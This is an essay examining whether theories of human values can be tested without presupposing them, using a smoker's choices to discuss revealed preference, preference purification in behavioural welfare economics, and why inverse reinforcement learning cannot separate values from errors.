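# Can a theory of human values be checked without presupposing those values?

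## What it would mean to check a theory of human values

A theory of values is an account of what given people value and what makes it true that they value it. An economist who infers a shopper's wants from her purchases relies on such a theory, and so does a doctor who asks a patient what matters to her before recommending an operation. Research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people would want, also relies on theories of values. Most of the technical papers surveyed in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adopt some form of utility maximisation, in which a single score represents everything a person wants.

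These theories conflict, so anyone who has to act on one needs a way to tell whether it is right. To learn what a person values from her choices, an observer has to know which choices were mistakes. To learn it from her words, he has to know when she is sincere and when she knows what she wants. But these seem to be judgements about what she values, which is what he is trying to find out.

### A smoker and three readings of her

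A woman buys a packet of cigarettes most days, says she wants to quit, and regrets each purchase. Many smokers are like her. VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, in *Adult Smoking Cessation*, estimated from a national survey that 28.8 million American adults smoked in 2022. About 68 per cent wanted to quit and 53 per cent had tried within the year, but fewer than 9 per cent had recently succeeded. Nayak, Pechacek and colleagues (2017), in *Regretting Ever Starting to Smoke*, asked about 1,300 smokers whether they would start again if they had it to do over. Of these, 71.5 per cent said no, about a fifth did not know, and about 8 per cent said yes.

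Someone who goes by the woman's purchases will conclude that she values smoking more than the money and the risk. Someone who goes by her statements will conclude that she values being free of cigarettes and buys them because she is addicted. Her regret fits a third account, on which she values a cigarette while she craves it and stops valuing it once the craving has gone, so there is no single ranking to find. Regret is also hard to interpret because the survey question was about ever having started, and a smoker can wish she had never started while sensibly judging that today's packet is worth the price to someone as addicted as she now is.

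Specialists are similarly divided. Holton and Berridge (2014), in *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, describe one camp that regards addiction as a brain disease that takes away control, and another that regards drug-taking as an ordinary choice driven by beliefs and desires. According to a reader's summary on *Savulescu and Foddy* (2020), a University at Buffalo discussion page about their work, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Bennett Foddy hold that nobody knows whether an addict values anything more than satisfying the addictive desire. If they are right, the smoker's declared wish to quit is weaker evidence of what the smoker values than it seems.

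This disagreement has affected government cost-benefit analysis. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed graphic warning labels for cigarette packets in 2010, it had to decide how much to subtract from the estimated benefit to smokers for the enjoyment they would lose by smoking less. Economists treat that enjoyment as consumer surplus, which is what a buyer gains beyond the price she pays. Levy, Norton and Smith (2016) describe the dispute in *Tobacco Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*. The agency first subtracted half of the health gains. Health charities called any subtraction improper, and an expert hired by the tobacco industry called the method arbitrary. Some economists, quoted in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Top Economists Tell FDA Its…*, wanted to leave out nearly all of the lost pleasure because they thought many smokers get little of it and are mostly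 staving off withdrawal. In its final analysis in 2011, the agency estimated that lost enjoyment cancelled between 10 and 93 per cent of the health benefit, depending on how much of that enjoyment one counted. It also tried inferring the net benefit from what smokers would pay for help with quitting, but the result was lower than the upper estimate of the rule's costs, so a theory of what smokers value could have decided whether the rule passed.

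### Three questions

People who argue about the smoker may be answering different questions. One is what she values, a descriptive question for psychology or social science. A descriptive account is wrong if it misstates the facts about her, for instance if it describes her as indifferent to her health when she lies awake worrying about it.

The conceptual question is what it means to value something. It might mean choosing it, feeling drawn to it, judging it good, or having a whole pattern of dispositions to act and react around it. A wrong answer classifies the facts about the smoker badly, even if all of those facts are correct. If valuing something just means choosing it, then nobody has ever acted against their own values, and a man who drinks weedkiller because he picked up the wrong bottle values weedkiller. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that work on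 AI alignment tends to treat preferences as values in concrete form, which is already a contestable answer to the conceptual question.

The normative question is what is worth valuing, or what she ought to pursue. Even if the descriptive account is perfect and she does rank the pleasure of smoking above ten more years of life, she could be wrong to do so. A health official who assumes that long life beats every pleasure could also be wrong. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that nobody can work out what ought to be done just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken.

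It is easy to confuse what people value with what is valuable. "She really values her health" can be a report about her or a polite way of saying that she should. Some philosophers connect the two questions on purpose. In *Dispositional theories of value*, an essay first published in 1989, Lewis (2009) proposed that a value is whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. On that definition, facts about people's dispositions bear on what is valuable, but somebody has to specify the ideal conditions, and Lewis listed this among the questions his definition raises. For example, anyone who says that a smoker's disposition should be assessed when she is free of craving has already taken a position on the craving.

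### Where a test can borrow its answer

A test of a theory of values starts with data, uses a rule to infer values from it, and ends with someone judging whether the result looks right. Any of these steps can inadvertently presuppose the theory being tested.

If purchases count as data and later regret does not, a theory that bases values on choice has an advantage. Even if all kinds of evidence count, researchers must still decide whose behaviour to use. Gabriel asks whether an AI system that learns values from human conduct should learn from everyone or leave out people who are manifestly unethical, and nobody can decide whom to exclude without relying on their own moral views. The number of answers a survey offers may also affect the results. Earlier American surveys had found that 91 and 85 per cent of smokers regretted starting, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that their own lower figure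 came partly from offering three possible answers instead of five.

The rule is harder to inspect because people usually leave it unstated. "She paid nine dollars for it, so it was worth at least nine dollars to her" follows only if she knew what she was buying and acted on stable preferences. Under that assumption, Levy and colleagues explain, her consumer surplus already includes her own valuation of the health risk, and no tax that makes her smoke less can make her better off. Without it, the same receipts support a different conclusion. More receipts would not help, since any pattern of behaviour fits many combinations of values and errors. Some economists therefore cite regret, arguing that smoking is irrational because most smokers started young and wish they had not. They use the regret to discount the purchases, but someone could just as well use the purchases to discount the regret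 as the kind of thing people tell interviewers. VanFrank and colleagues themselves warn that social desirability may affect their respondents' answers.

Suppose an analyst runs his method on a smoker, and the output is that she values nicotine above living to see her grandchildren. He decides that the method has gone wrong. He may well be right, but he judged the output against his own idea of what she values. If he keeps adjusting the method until the output matches that idea, the match is no evidence for the theory.

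### Circular tests and ordinary measurement

All measurement relies on theory, so relying on theory is not enough to discredit a check on a theory of human values. A nurse who reads a thermometer relies on claims about how it responds to heat, even if she has never thought about them. If those claims were false, her reading would be worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) treats every use of observational evidence as theory-laden in this sense.

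Using a theory in its own test is vicious if it guarantees a favourable result. Suppose a theorist holds that the smoker values health above cigarettes. He classes every cigarette purchase as a lapse because it conflicts with that ranking, then reports that her other choices support the ranking. No purchase could have counted against his theory. Robert Millikan, the physicist who measured the charge of the electron by watching drops of oil, also assumed part of what was at issue. He designed his experiment on the assumption that charge comes in fixed units, but this did not guarantee a favourable result, because he could still have obtained numbers that fitted no fixed unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this example from the philosopher James Woodward.

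Even when data depend heavily on a theory, researchers can find out how much of the result comes from the theory. *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2025) describes several methods astronomers use, one of which is to weaken the assumptions and see how much the result changes. The FDA's range of 10 to 93 per cent is a crude version of this test, and its width shows how little could be concluded from the purchases alone.

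A check on a theory is independent if it could go against the theory and if someone who rejects the theory could accept its data and assumptions. Peter Kosso makes the related point in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Observation* (1998) that an observation can rely on theory without being circular, as long as that theory is independent of the one being tested. A check is more independent when more of its possible results would count against the theory, and when a larger share of the theory's opponents could accept its assumptions. For example, the chemists Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what burning was, but when they mixed a gas with nitric oxide over water they reported the same water levels, and each could use the other's figures.

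Radiocarbon dating is an easy example of a method that can be checked without presupposing it. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, and after death it decays at a known rate, so the amount left in a piece of wood indicates its age. The inference assumes that the air has always held about the same proportion of carbon-14. The chemist Willard Libby and his colleague James Arnold tested the method on objects whose age they knew by other means. The samples in Libby (1949) included redwood with a sequence of rings from 1031 to 928 BC, and a deck board from the funerary boat of the pharaoh Sesostris III, which the Egyptologist John Wilson dated to 1843 BC, give or take fifty years. Ring counting and Egyptian chronology also require assumptions, but someone who rejected radiocarbon dating could accept both. The radiocarbon results could also disagree with the independent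 dates. Libby recalled in *Archaeology and Radiocarbon Dating* that the first date, for acacia wood from the tomb of Zoser, came out at 3,979 years, while Wilson had estimated 4,650.

Even this independence has limits. A tree-ring count is a more reliable standard than a historian's estimate. Scientists also found that the amount of carbon-14 in the air had varied, so they began using tree rings to correct radiocarbon dates. Agreement with those same rings was then no longer evidence for the method.

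Everyone can agree on how many packets the smoker bought and what she told the interviewer. But the disputants have no obvious equivalent of tree rings, an agreed case in which they already know her values and could test a rule. Her purchases, her words and her regrets might serve as checks on one another, though measures that agree in ordinary life may disagree in unfamiliar conditions.

### The problem of the criterion

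The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces the general form of this puzzle to Sextus Empiricus, who recorded the arguments of the ancient Greek sceptics, and credits its place in current philosophy mainly to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, begins with a pile of apples, which anyone can sort into good and bad because people already know how a good apple looks and tastes. Beliefs are harder to sort, because a person needs a standard to recognise the true ones, but she can't check whether the standard picks them out unless she already knows which they are. Michael DePaul has posed a moral version, which asks which actions are right and what the criteria of right action are. A version for the smoker would ask what she values and how anyone can tell.

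Of the three responses Chisholm recognised, he chose particularism, which starts from cases. A particularist reasons that he knows this is a hand, so any theory that implies otherwise is false. In the smoker's case, he might start from the near certainty that she does not want lung cancer and reject any rule that implies she does. But this gives no argument to someone who doubts the starting case, and with addiction, people dispute the cases that most need settling.

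Methodism, in Chisholm's sense, starts from a standard. Hume judged beliefs by their relation to sense experience; an economist might hold that people value whatever they choose, and accept whatever that implies about the smoker. Chisholm objected that starting from so broad a rule is arbitrary. He added that Hume's rule excluded good beliefs along with bad ones, since it left Hume unable to know that there are trees or houses. The man with the weedkiller is a problem for the economist's rule.

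The sceptic suspends judgement, arguing that neither question can be answered until the other has been. The FDA did something similar. In 2014 it estimated that lost enjoyment would offset 67 to 84 per cent of smokers' health gains from a rule on cigars and e-cigarettes. In the final version of 2016 it declined to quantify the benefits, and calculated only how large they would have to be to cover the costs. This was a respectable way to avoid a bad estimate, but someone still had to decide whether to issue the rule.

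Chisholm thought that all three responses, including his own, beg the question. Even the sceptic assumes that neither question can be answered independently of the other. Later philosophers have tried adjusting cases and standards to each other until they fit, but they disagree about whether this also begs the question.

In this general form, however, the problem arises in every subject. If it meant that nobody could check a theory of values, it would also mean that nobody could check radiocarbon dating. Yet Libby's redwood was a useful check on that method, even though it didn't refute scepticism. A check on a theory of values could be just as useful if it rested on something that the theory's actual opponents accept. In the smoker's case, they accept the receipts and the interview transcript, but start to disagree as soon as anyone draws a conclusion from them.

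## How economists test choices and correct them for mistakes

Since the 1930s economists have tried to infer what people want from what they buy. They have a formal test of whether a set of purchases could come from one stable ranking of the options. When people fail the test, some economists set aside the choices that look like mistakes. Critics reply that nobody can pick out the mistakes without already knowing what the person wants.

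### Revealed preference and its test

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed starting from purchases alone, without guessing at the satisfaction behind them. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, economists say that A is revealed preferred to B. If her ranking of baskets never changes and she always buys the highest-ranked one she can afford, she will never buy B when she could have afforded A. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference, and anyone with her receipts can check whether her purchases satisfy it.

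A shop sells only bread and cheese. On Monday a loaf costs 1 and a cheese costs 2, and a shopper buys two loaves and four cheeses for 10. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys four loaves and two cheeses, again for 10. Tuesday's basket would have cost only 8 on Monday (4 × 1 + 2 × 2), and Monday's basket would have cost only 8 on Tuesday (2 × 2 + 4 × 1). On each day she passed over a basket she could afford, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other. She can't have been indifferent between them, because on either day she could have bought the other basket and spent the remaining 2 on extra food.

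The receipts therefore rule out her always acting on a stable ranking that puts more food above less. They don't show which purchase, if either, was a mistake. She may have misread a label on Monday or Tuesday, or she may have made no mistake and had a guest on Tuesday who dislikes cheese.

In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the test to longer chains, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. People can easily form such circular preferences without misreading anything. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, imagines someone who compares flats two at a time and prefers the one with more advantages. The first flat is small and close to nature, with a medium commute. The second is medium-sized and far from nature, with a short commute, so it beats the first on size and commute. The third is large and a medium distance from nature, with a long commute, so it beats the second on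 size and nature. But the first beats the third on nature and commute. To pass the test, the person must drop one of the three preferences, but the test gives no reason to drop any particular one.

How often people pass a consistency test depends on what the experimenters vary. James Andreoni and John Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, had 176 students divide money between themselves and someone else at a series of exchange rates. About nine in ten passed, and more than 98 per cent either passed or came very close. People do much worse when the options stay the same and only the wording changes. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, recount an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease that threatens 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72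 per cent took the certain option. A second group faced the same programmes, but the certain option was described as 400 people dying, and only 22 per cent took it. If the two groups were alike, at most half of the people could have given the same answer to both versions.

The smoker would probably pass the price test. She buys a packet most days at a price that hardly moves, so she has few opportunities to contradict herself. Someone who thinks she values smoking and someone who thinks she is addicted would both expect her to pass. Both can accept the test as an independent check on whether her purchases are consistent, but the result would not favor either view.

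### When choice and preference part

A person can pass every consistency test and still choose something other than what she prefers. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s. His *Rational Fools* (1977) discusses commitment, in which someone chooses an option she believes is worse for her than another available one, for example out of duty. When the smoker visits a friend with asthma, she leaves her cigarettes in her bag all evening. An observer who equates choice with preference has to conclude that she would rather not smoke that night, although she is longing to.

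Many economists answer that by "preference" they mean only a ranking that describes choices. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls this the behaviourist conception and notes that it lets economists leave open how the mind produces a choice and include agents that lack the mental capacities required for preferences in the ordinary sense. On this definition, the polite smoker prefers to abstain at her friend's house, and an economist forecasting how a tax will affect sales needs no other notion of preference.

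The definition protects the forecast, but it doesn't establish whether she is better off with what she chose. Some economists accept this and use "welfare" only as a technical name for the ranking. But an official who relies on that ranking to decide whether warning labels benefit smokers is using the word in its ordinary sense again. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argues more modestly that people's preferences are evidence of what is good for them if they are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of how to do it. As Fumagalli notes, Hausman concedes that people often fail to meet these conditions. Whether the smoker meets them while craving a cigarette is part of the original dispute.

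### Bernheim and Rangel's method

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to base their method on people's choices while allowing for conflicts among those choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes the method. The analyst first divides each situation into the objects on offer and the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the setting that may sway the choice but that the analyst treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare. In a cafeteria, the dishes are objects and their positions on the counter are ancillary conditions.

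The analyst then compares the objects across all the conditions. One object is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes takes one and sometimes the other, the method leaves the pair unranked. Because this can leave many pairs unranked, Bernheim and Rangel have the analyst delete suspect choices and compare the rest. A choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or carry out what she wanted to do.

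Suppose the smoker passes the shop once a day for thirty days. On 26 days she is craving a cigarette and buys a packet. On the other four she has just smoked one and walks past. Neither option is unambiguously better, because she has chosen each when the other was available. If the analyst deletes the choices she made while craving, only the four refusals remain, and keeping her money counts as better for her. But he could instead delete the four refusals, arguing that a smoker who has just had a cigarette can't properly imagine wanting the next one, and then buying the packet counts as better.

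Some experimental evidence supports both deletions. Infante and colleagues describe a study by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen in which office workers chose a snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Their hunger when choosing evidently affected which snack they picked for the following week. The study doesn't show whether the hungry workers gave hunger too much weight or the others gave it too little.

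In later work Bernheim gave a narrower definition of a mistake, which Fumagalli quotes. A person's choice is a mistake only if her understanding of the options conflicts with the information available to her, and she would choose a different option if she understood them correctly. Researchers can look for evidence of both conditions by asking factual questions with checkable answers, using eye-tracking to see whether she looked at an option, and repeating the choice after correcting her. For instance, a smoker might believe that a brand labelled "light" is harmless and stop buying it once she learns otherwise. Someone who thinks that smoking is worth the risk could accept that this shows the smoker's earlier purchases were mistakes.

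The deletion step requires little judgement about welfare when the alleged impairment is a false belief. It requires more when the alleged impairment is a person's failure to do what she wanted, because the analyst has to know what she wanted. The first step also involves a judgement. Classing craving as an ancillary condition means deciding that relief from craving is no part of what makes a cigarette good for a smoker, whereas an economist might call that relief the main thing she is paying for.

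The method gives a range of values when nobody can demonstrate a mistake. In an experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12. An analyst who cannot fault either way of asking would have to report both figures. Bernheim admits that his approach may not distinguish well between options when inconsistent choices are widespread. It may fail to rank any of the disputed options for a smoker who knows the risks and changes her mind several times a day.

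### The inner rational agent

Other economists want a complete ranking, and try to get one by asking what a person would choose if she made no mistakes. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Nudge*, use as their standard what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to philosophers' full-information accounts of a person's good. Hausman calls reconstructing these mistake-free choices "preference purification".

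Infante and colleagues test the idea on Thaler and Sunstein's example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to take whatever is at the front of the counter. The director has to put something there, and wants to make her customers better off as they themselves would judge it. One customer, Joe, picks whichever of the cake and the fruit is in front. To find out which he really prefers, the director must work out what he would choose without his limitations. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact, but is otherwise like Joe. They ask whether SuperReasoner's choice would still depend on where the cake is.

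They see no reason why it wouldn't. SuperReasoner knows precisely how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He could instantly apply a correct formula for combining the two, but no theory of rational choice supplies one. He may conclude that neither option is better, all things considered. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. If rationality required ranking every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking, but it would be odd to say that Joe had held this invented ranking all along.

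Infante and colleagues argue that purification therefore assumes an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They object that psychologists have found no such agent. Psychology explains Joe's choices by how his attention shifts between taste and health as the display changes. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

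Economists accept some corrections to people's choices. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, many households pay more than they need to. It is reasonable to call this a mistake because anyone can rank the tariffs by price without asking what the household thinks of them. An analyst can correct a smoker in the same way if she pays nine dollars for a packet that costs eight next door because she missed the sign. But there is no such outside ranking for the choice between smoking and not smoking.

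Economists can also purify preferences by calculation. Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They assume that the correct standard is expected utility theory, in which a rational person multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds the results and chooses the option with the highest total. Their method fits a psychological model to the patient's answers, with terms for distorted probabilities and for extra sensitivity to losses. It then resets those terms to the neutral values that expected utility theory requires, and the doctor uses the corrected model to choose the treatment.

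Infante and colleagues show what is wrong with this by applying it to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles. In the first choice, a person can have $500,000 for certain, or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The second is between an 11 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2.5 million in the second. If *s* is the utility of $500,000, *b* is the utility of $2.5 million and winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first choice implies that *s* > 0.10*b* + 0.89*s*, and so 0.11*s* > 0.10*b*. The second implies that 0.10*b* > 0.11*s*, which contradicts the first.

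As with the shopper's two baskets, the contradiction doesn't show which choice to change. The doctor's corrected model would resolve it by treating the person as if she had misjudged the probabilities. But the experimenters have just told her the probabilities, and if they asked her the chance of winning nothing in the first gamble, she would presumably say 1 per cent, which would show that she holds no such false belief. Infante and colleagues would accept the doctor's calculation as a way of tidying the data so that he can reach a decision, as long as nobody claims to have discovered preferences the patient already had.

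The smoker is a better candidate for purification than Joe. Suppose she threw away her cigarettes, told her family she was quitting and started again within the week. Infante and colleagues concede that it may be reasonable to model a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit as having two systems, one that plans and another that responds automatically to cues. But removing the automatic system does not determine what the planning system would choose. With complete self-control, she would carry out whatever she decided, which might be to quit or to enjoy three cigarettes a day. An analyst who assumes she would quit is supplying the preference that purification was supposed to identify.

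### Hausman's reply and Joe at the mirror

Hausman answered that purification needs no inner agent. In his version of the case, Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes these ordinary facts about a real person as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than the pleasure of sweets. He concludes that Joe's purified preference is for fruit.

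Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) respond in *‘On the Econ within’* by retelling the story without the loaded word "binges". Their Joe cares about both his health and life's small pleasures. He admires people who stick to their resolutions, but thinks there is a place for spontaneity. At the cafeteria counter he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. Later, no longer hungry, he looks at his waistline in the mirror and regrets his choice. But if he had left most of his money at home and could afford only the fruit, he might have regretted that at the counter. To count only the first regret, Hausman has to assume that Joe reasons correctly at the mirror and not at the counter. Asking Joe which of the two is his true self doesn't help, since his answer may also depend on where he is standing.

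Regret alone cannot show which choice was the mistake. But one regret may be more common or last longer than the other, and researchers could check this by questioning the smoker at random moments over several months, including when she is craving. If she wished she were free of cigarettes even while craving one, the analogy with Joe would fail, because her judgement would be the same in both situations even though her purchases differed. Someone who thinks the smoker values smoking could accept this procedure, and might be right about the result.

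### Purified preferences as coherent ones

Some defenders of purification now imagine the smallest set of changes that would make a person's attitudes fit together, and call the resulting preferences purified, instead of looking for preferences already inside her. Their standard is structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, regardless of how she came to have them. It requires, for example, that if you intend to achieve something, and believe that a certain step is necessary and up to you, then you intend to take that step.

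On this account, the smoker's attitudes clearly conflict, because she intends to stay healthy and believes that this requires her to stop smoking, yet intends to buy another packet. If she gave up the intention to buy and formed an intention to stop, her attitudes would fit together, and no psychologist would have to find a rational agent inside her. But they would also fit together if she gave up the intention to stay healthy, and it isn't obvious that this would be a larger change. There would also be no conflict if she believed that she could not stop, because the requirement applies only to steps that she thinks are up to her. Specialists dispute whether an addict can stop.

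Defenders can break the tie by appealing to the common view that health is usually good for people. That is sensible, but this judgement about what is good for her comes from outside her attitudes.

Thoma, who finds this version of purification more plausible than the inner agent, thinks the difficulty is general. She grants that rational people would have complete and consistent preferences, but argues that it doesn't follow that there is one set of preferences a given person would have if she were rational. Thoma calls this inference the precision fallacy. Someone choosing between flats may have no settled view about how many minutes of commuting an extra room is worth. Rationality may require her to settle on one, but neither rationality nor her existing desires determine which, so until she does there may be no fact about which flat is better for her. Thoma adds that officials who settle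 such questions for people are unlikely to do so at random, and that discussions of nudging tend to assume people really prefer the healthier option. She thinks Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids the fallacy because it can leave options unranked.

This affects the smoker only if her desires are unsettled. If she has a definite view about how much pleasure a year of life is worth, and buys cigarettes contrary to it, then that view is there for purification to recover. Her purchases don't show whether she has one.

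### The impossibility result

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev express the disagreement as four axioms. They define a context as a combination of features that influence a choice but that the theorist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. C<sub>γ</sub> stands for the person's choices in context γ, and ≻<sub>γ</sub> for what is better for her in that context.

| Axiom | Formal statement | Applied to the smoker |
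|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | *x* ≻<sub>γ</sub> *y* only if *x* C<sub>γ′</sub> *y* in at least one context γ′; and *x* ≻<sub>γ</sub> *y* if *x* C<sub>γ′</sub> *y* in every context γ′ | Abstaining can be better for her only if she would choose it in some context, and must be better if she would choose it in all of them |
| Choice context-independence | C<sub>γ</sub> = C<sub>γ′</sub> for all γ, γ′ | She makes the same choice whether or not she is craving |
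| Normative context-independence | ≻<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ′</sub> for all γ, γ′ | What is better for her does not depend on whether she is craving |
| Consumer sovereignty | C<sub>γ</sub> = ≻<sub>γ</sub> for all γ | Whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context |

Traditional economics could accept all four axioms. If a person makes the same choice in every context, then by normative individualism the option she chooses is better for her in every context. The other two axioms follow. Choice context-independence is the only one of the four that describes behaviour, and experiments like the disease experiment count against it.

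Without it, the last two axioms conflict. The smoker buys a packet when she is craving and declines one when she isn't. Consumer sovereignty implies that buying is better for her when she is craving and worse when she isn't. Normative context-independence rules this out, because it requires the same ranking in both contexts. Normative individualism doesn't resolve the conflict, since she has chosen each option in some context. The theorist has to give up either the smoker's authority over each choice or the single stable ranking, and the smoker's choices don't determine which.

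*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* concludes that there may be no general strategy for inferring true preferences from incoherent behaviour, because purification depends on normative context-independence, which is hard to justify for people whose behaviour varies with context. Particular mistakes can still be corrected. For example, anyone can compare prices and show that the household on the wrong energy tariff has made a mistake. But no method can take inconsistent choices as its only input, respect every one of them and still produce a single ranking.

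Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2025), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, regard normative individualism as probably the most desirable of these principles. A health official violates it by declaring that abstaining is better for someone who would choose to smoke in every context. To respect this principle while allowing for errors, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev propose consumer autonomy, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty. They still think theorists must state openly which values they rely on.

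### Informed preferences

Fumagalli thinks the critics have defeated only the more ambitious theories. He rejects the view that a person's welfare consists in getting whatever she actually prefers, and the view that it consists in getting what she would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive ability. He defends a position in between, that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. These are preferences a person can form from accurate information and careful judgement, and they need only be reasonably consistent.

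He answers the charge about inner agents by saying that these conditions apply to the preferences, not to the process that produced them. An analyst can check whether someone has the relevant facts and whether her choices are circular without a theory of what goes on inside her. He also rejects the charge that nobody can reconstruct informed preferences from inconsistent choices, because he thinks most people's choices are consistent enough to do so. Analysts can start from the consistent part of someone's choices and add evidence from eye-tracking and factual questions. Where conflicts remain, they can give upper and lower limits.

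He also cites experiments in which people who noticed that their preferences ran in a circle were willing to revise them. An analyst could similarly show the shopper both receipts and ask which purchase she would change. Her answer would be evidence about which purchase was the mistake, and it might surprise the analyst. The statistician Leonard Savage tried something similar on himself. He made the usual choices in the Allais paradox, then rewrote the gambles as numbered lottery tickets and changed his second choice. Infante and colleagues reply that a different sequence of reflections might have led him to change the first. Experimenters could test this possibility by varying the order and seeing whether people still revise the same choice.

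Fumagalli's argument is weaker where he has to connect informed preferences to welfare. He says satisfying informed and consistent preferences tends to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs". Someone who disputes his theory will ask how he measures those payoffs. He concedes that reconstructing informed preferences typically depends on evaluative assumptions about welfare, and says this is because the concept of welfare is partly evaluative. If he is right, rival theories have the same problem, but that doesn't make his assumptions acceptable to their supporters.

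His conditions would discount the purchases of a smoker who underestimates the risk of lung cancer, or who has never heard of nicotine patches and would use them if she had. They help less with a smoker who knows all this. Her preferences may be informed and consistent at any given moment, but in the evening she may prefer to smoke and the next morning prefer to quit. An analyst could show her the conflict and ask which preference she would revise. If her answer at breakfast differs from her answer in the shop, he can still set limits, but they will include both buying cigarettes and not buying them.

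## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Computer scientists also try to infer what people want from their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a programmer gives a program a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and the program learns by trial and error to maximise its total score. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Nobody knows how to write down the scores for most of what people care about, so inverse reinforcement learning starts from a record of what someone did in various situations and looks for the reward function she was acting on.

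Economists have a method nearly identical to inverse reinforcement learning, called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields. Researchers in each usually assume that a person acts to get the most reward in the long run, given her beliefs about the consequences. They want the reward function because it lets them predict behaviour in conditions that nobody has observed. For example, economists estimated what Danish car buyers want, then used the result to calculate what would happen if Denmark cut its tax on new cars, long one of the world's highest, and raised its tax on petrol.

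### What a rational smoker's behaviour leaves open

Suppose the smoker is either craving a cigarette or calm whenever she passes the shop. If she buys cigarettes and smokes, she will be calm the next time she passes. If she walks past, she will be craving. An observer sees that she buys when she is craving and walks past when she is calm. He assumes she is rational and values a reward the next time she passes half as much as a reward now. Either of the following reward functions would lead her to behave like this.

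| Situation and action | Next situation | Pleasure scores | Relief scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, buys | Calm | 4 | −1 |
| Craving, walks past | Craving | 0 | 0 |
| Calm, buys | Calm | 0 | 5 |
| Calm, walks past | Craving | 0 | 10 |

Under the pleasure scores, she enjoys a cigarette when she is craving one and cares about nothing else. Under the relief scores, she dislikes every cigarette but puts up with one when she is craving because she likes being calm. Under both sets of scores, she does better in the long run if she buys when craving (by about 2.7 points) and walks past when calm (by about 1.3 points).

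The relief scores come from the pleasure scores by a general formula:

r̃(*s*, *a*) = r(*s*, *a*) + Φ(*s*) − β E[Φ(*s*′)]

r(*s*, *a*) is the original score for action *a* in situation *s*, *s*′ is the next situation, E is the average over possible next situations, and β is the weight on rewards one step later, which is one half in this example. The "potential" Φ can assign any number to each situation. Here it is 10 for calm and 0 for craving, so buying while craving gets a new score of 4 + 0 − ½ × 10 = −1.

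The formula leaves behaviour unchanged because the extra terms cancel. The smoker gains 10 points for being calm, but she already lost the same 10 points, discounted, on the step that made her calm. Over any sequence of actions, only the potential of her starting situation is left, which she can't change. Computer scientists call adding such terms reward shaping.

The same holds for a smoker who is only noisily rational, meaning that she picks each action with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its long-run value, so better actions are more likely but not certain. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that her behaviour in a given situation depends only on the differences in value between the actions open to her. Kang (2026) gives the proof in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, and credits the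 economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar with the converse, that if two reward functions produce the same noisily rational behaviour in the same environment, they must differ by a potential.

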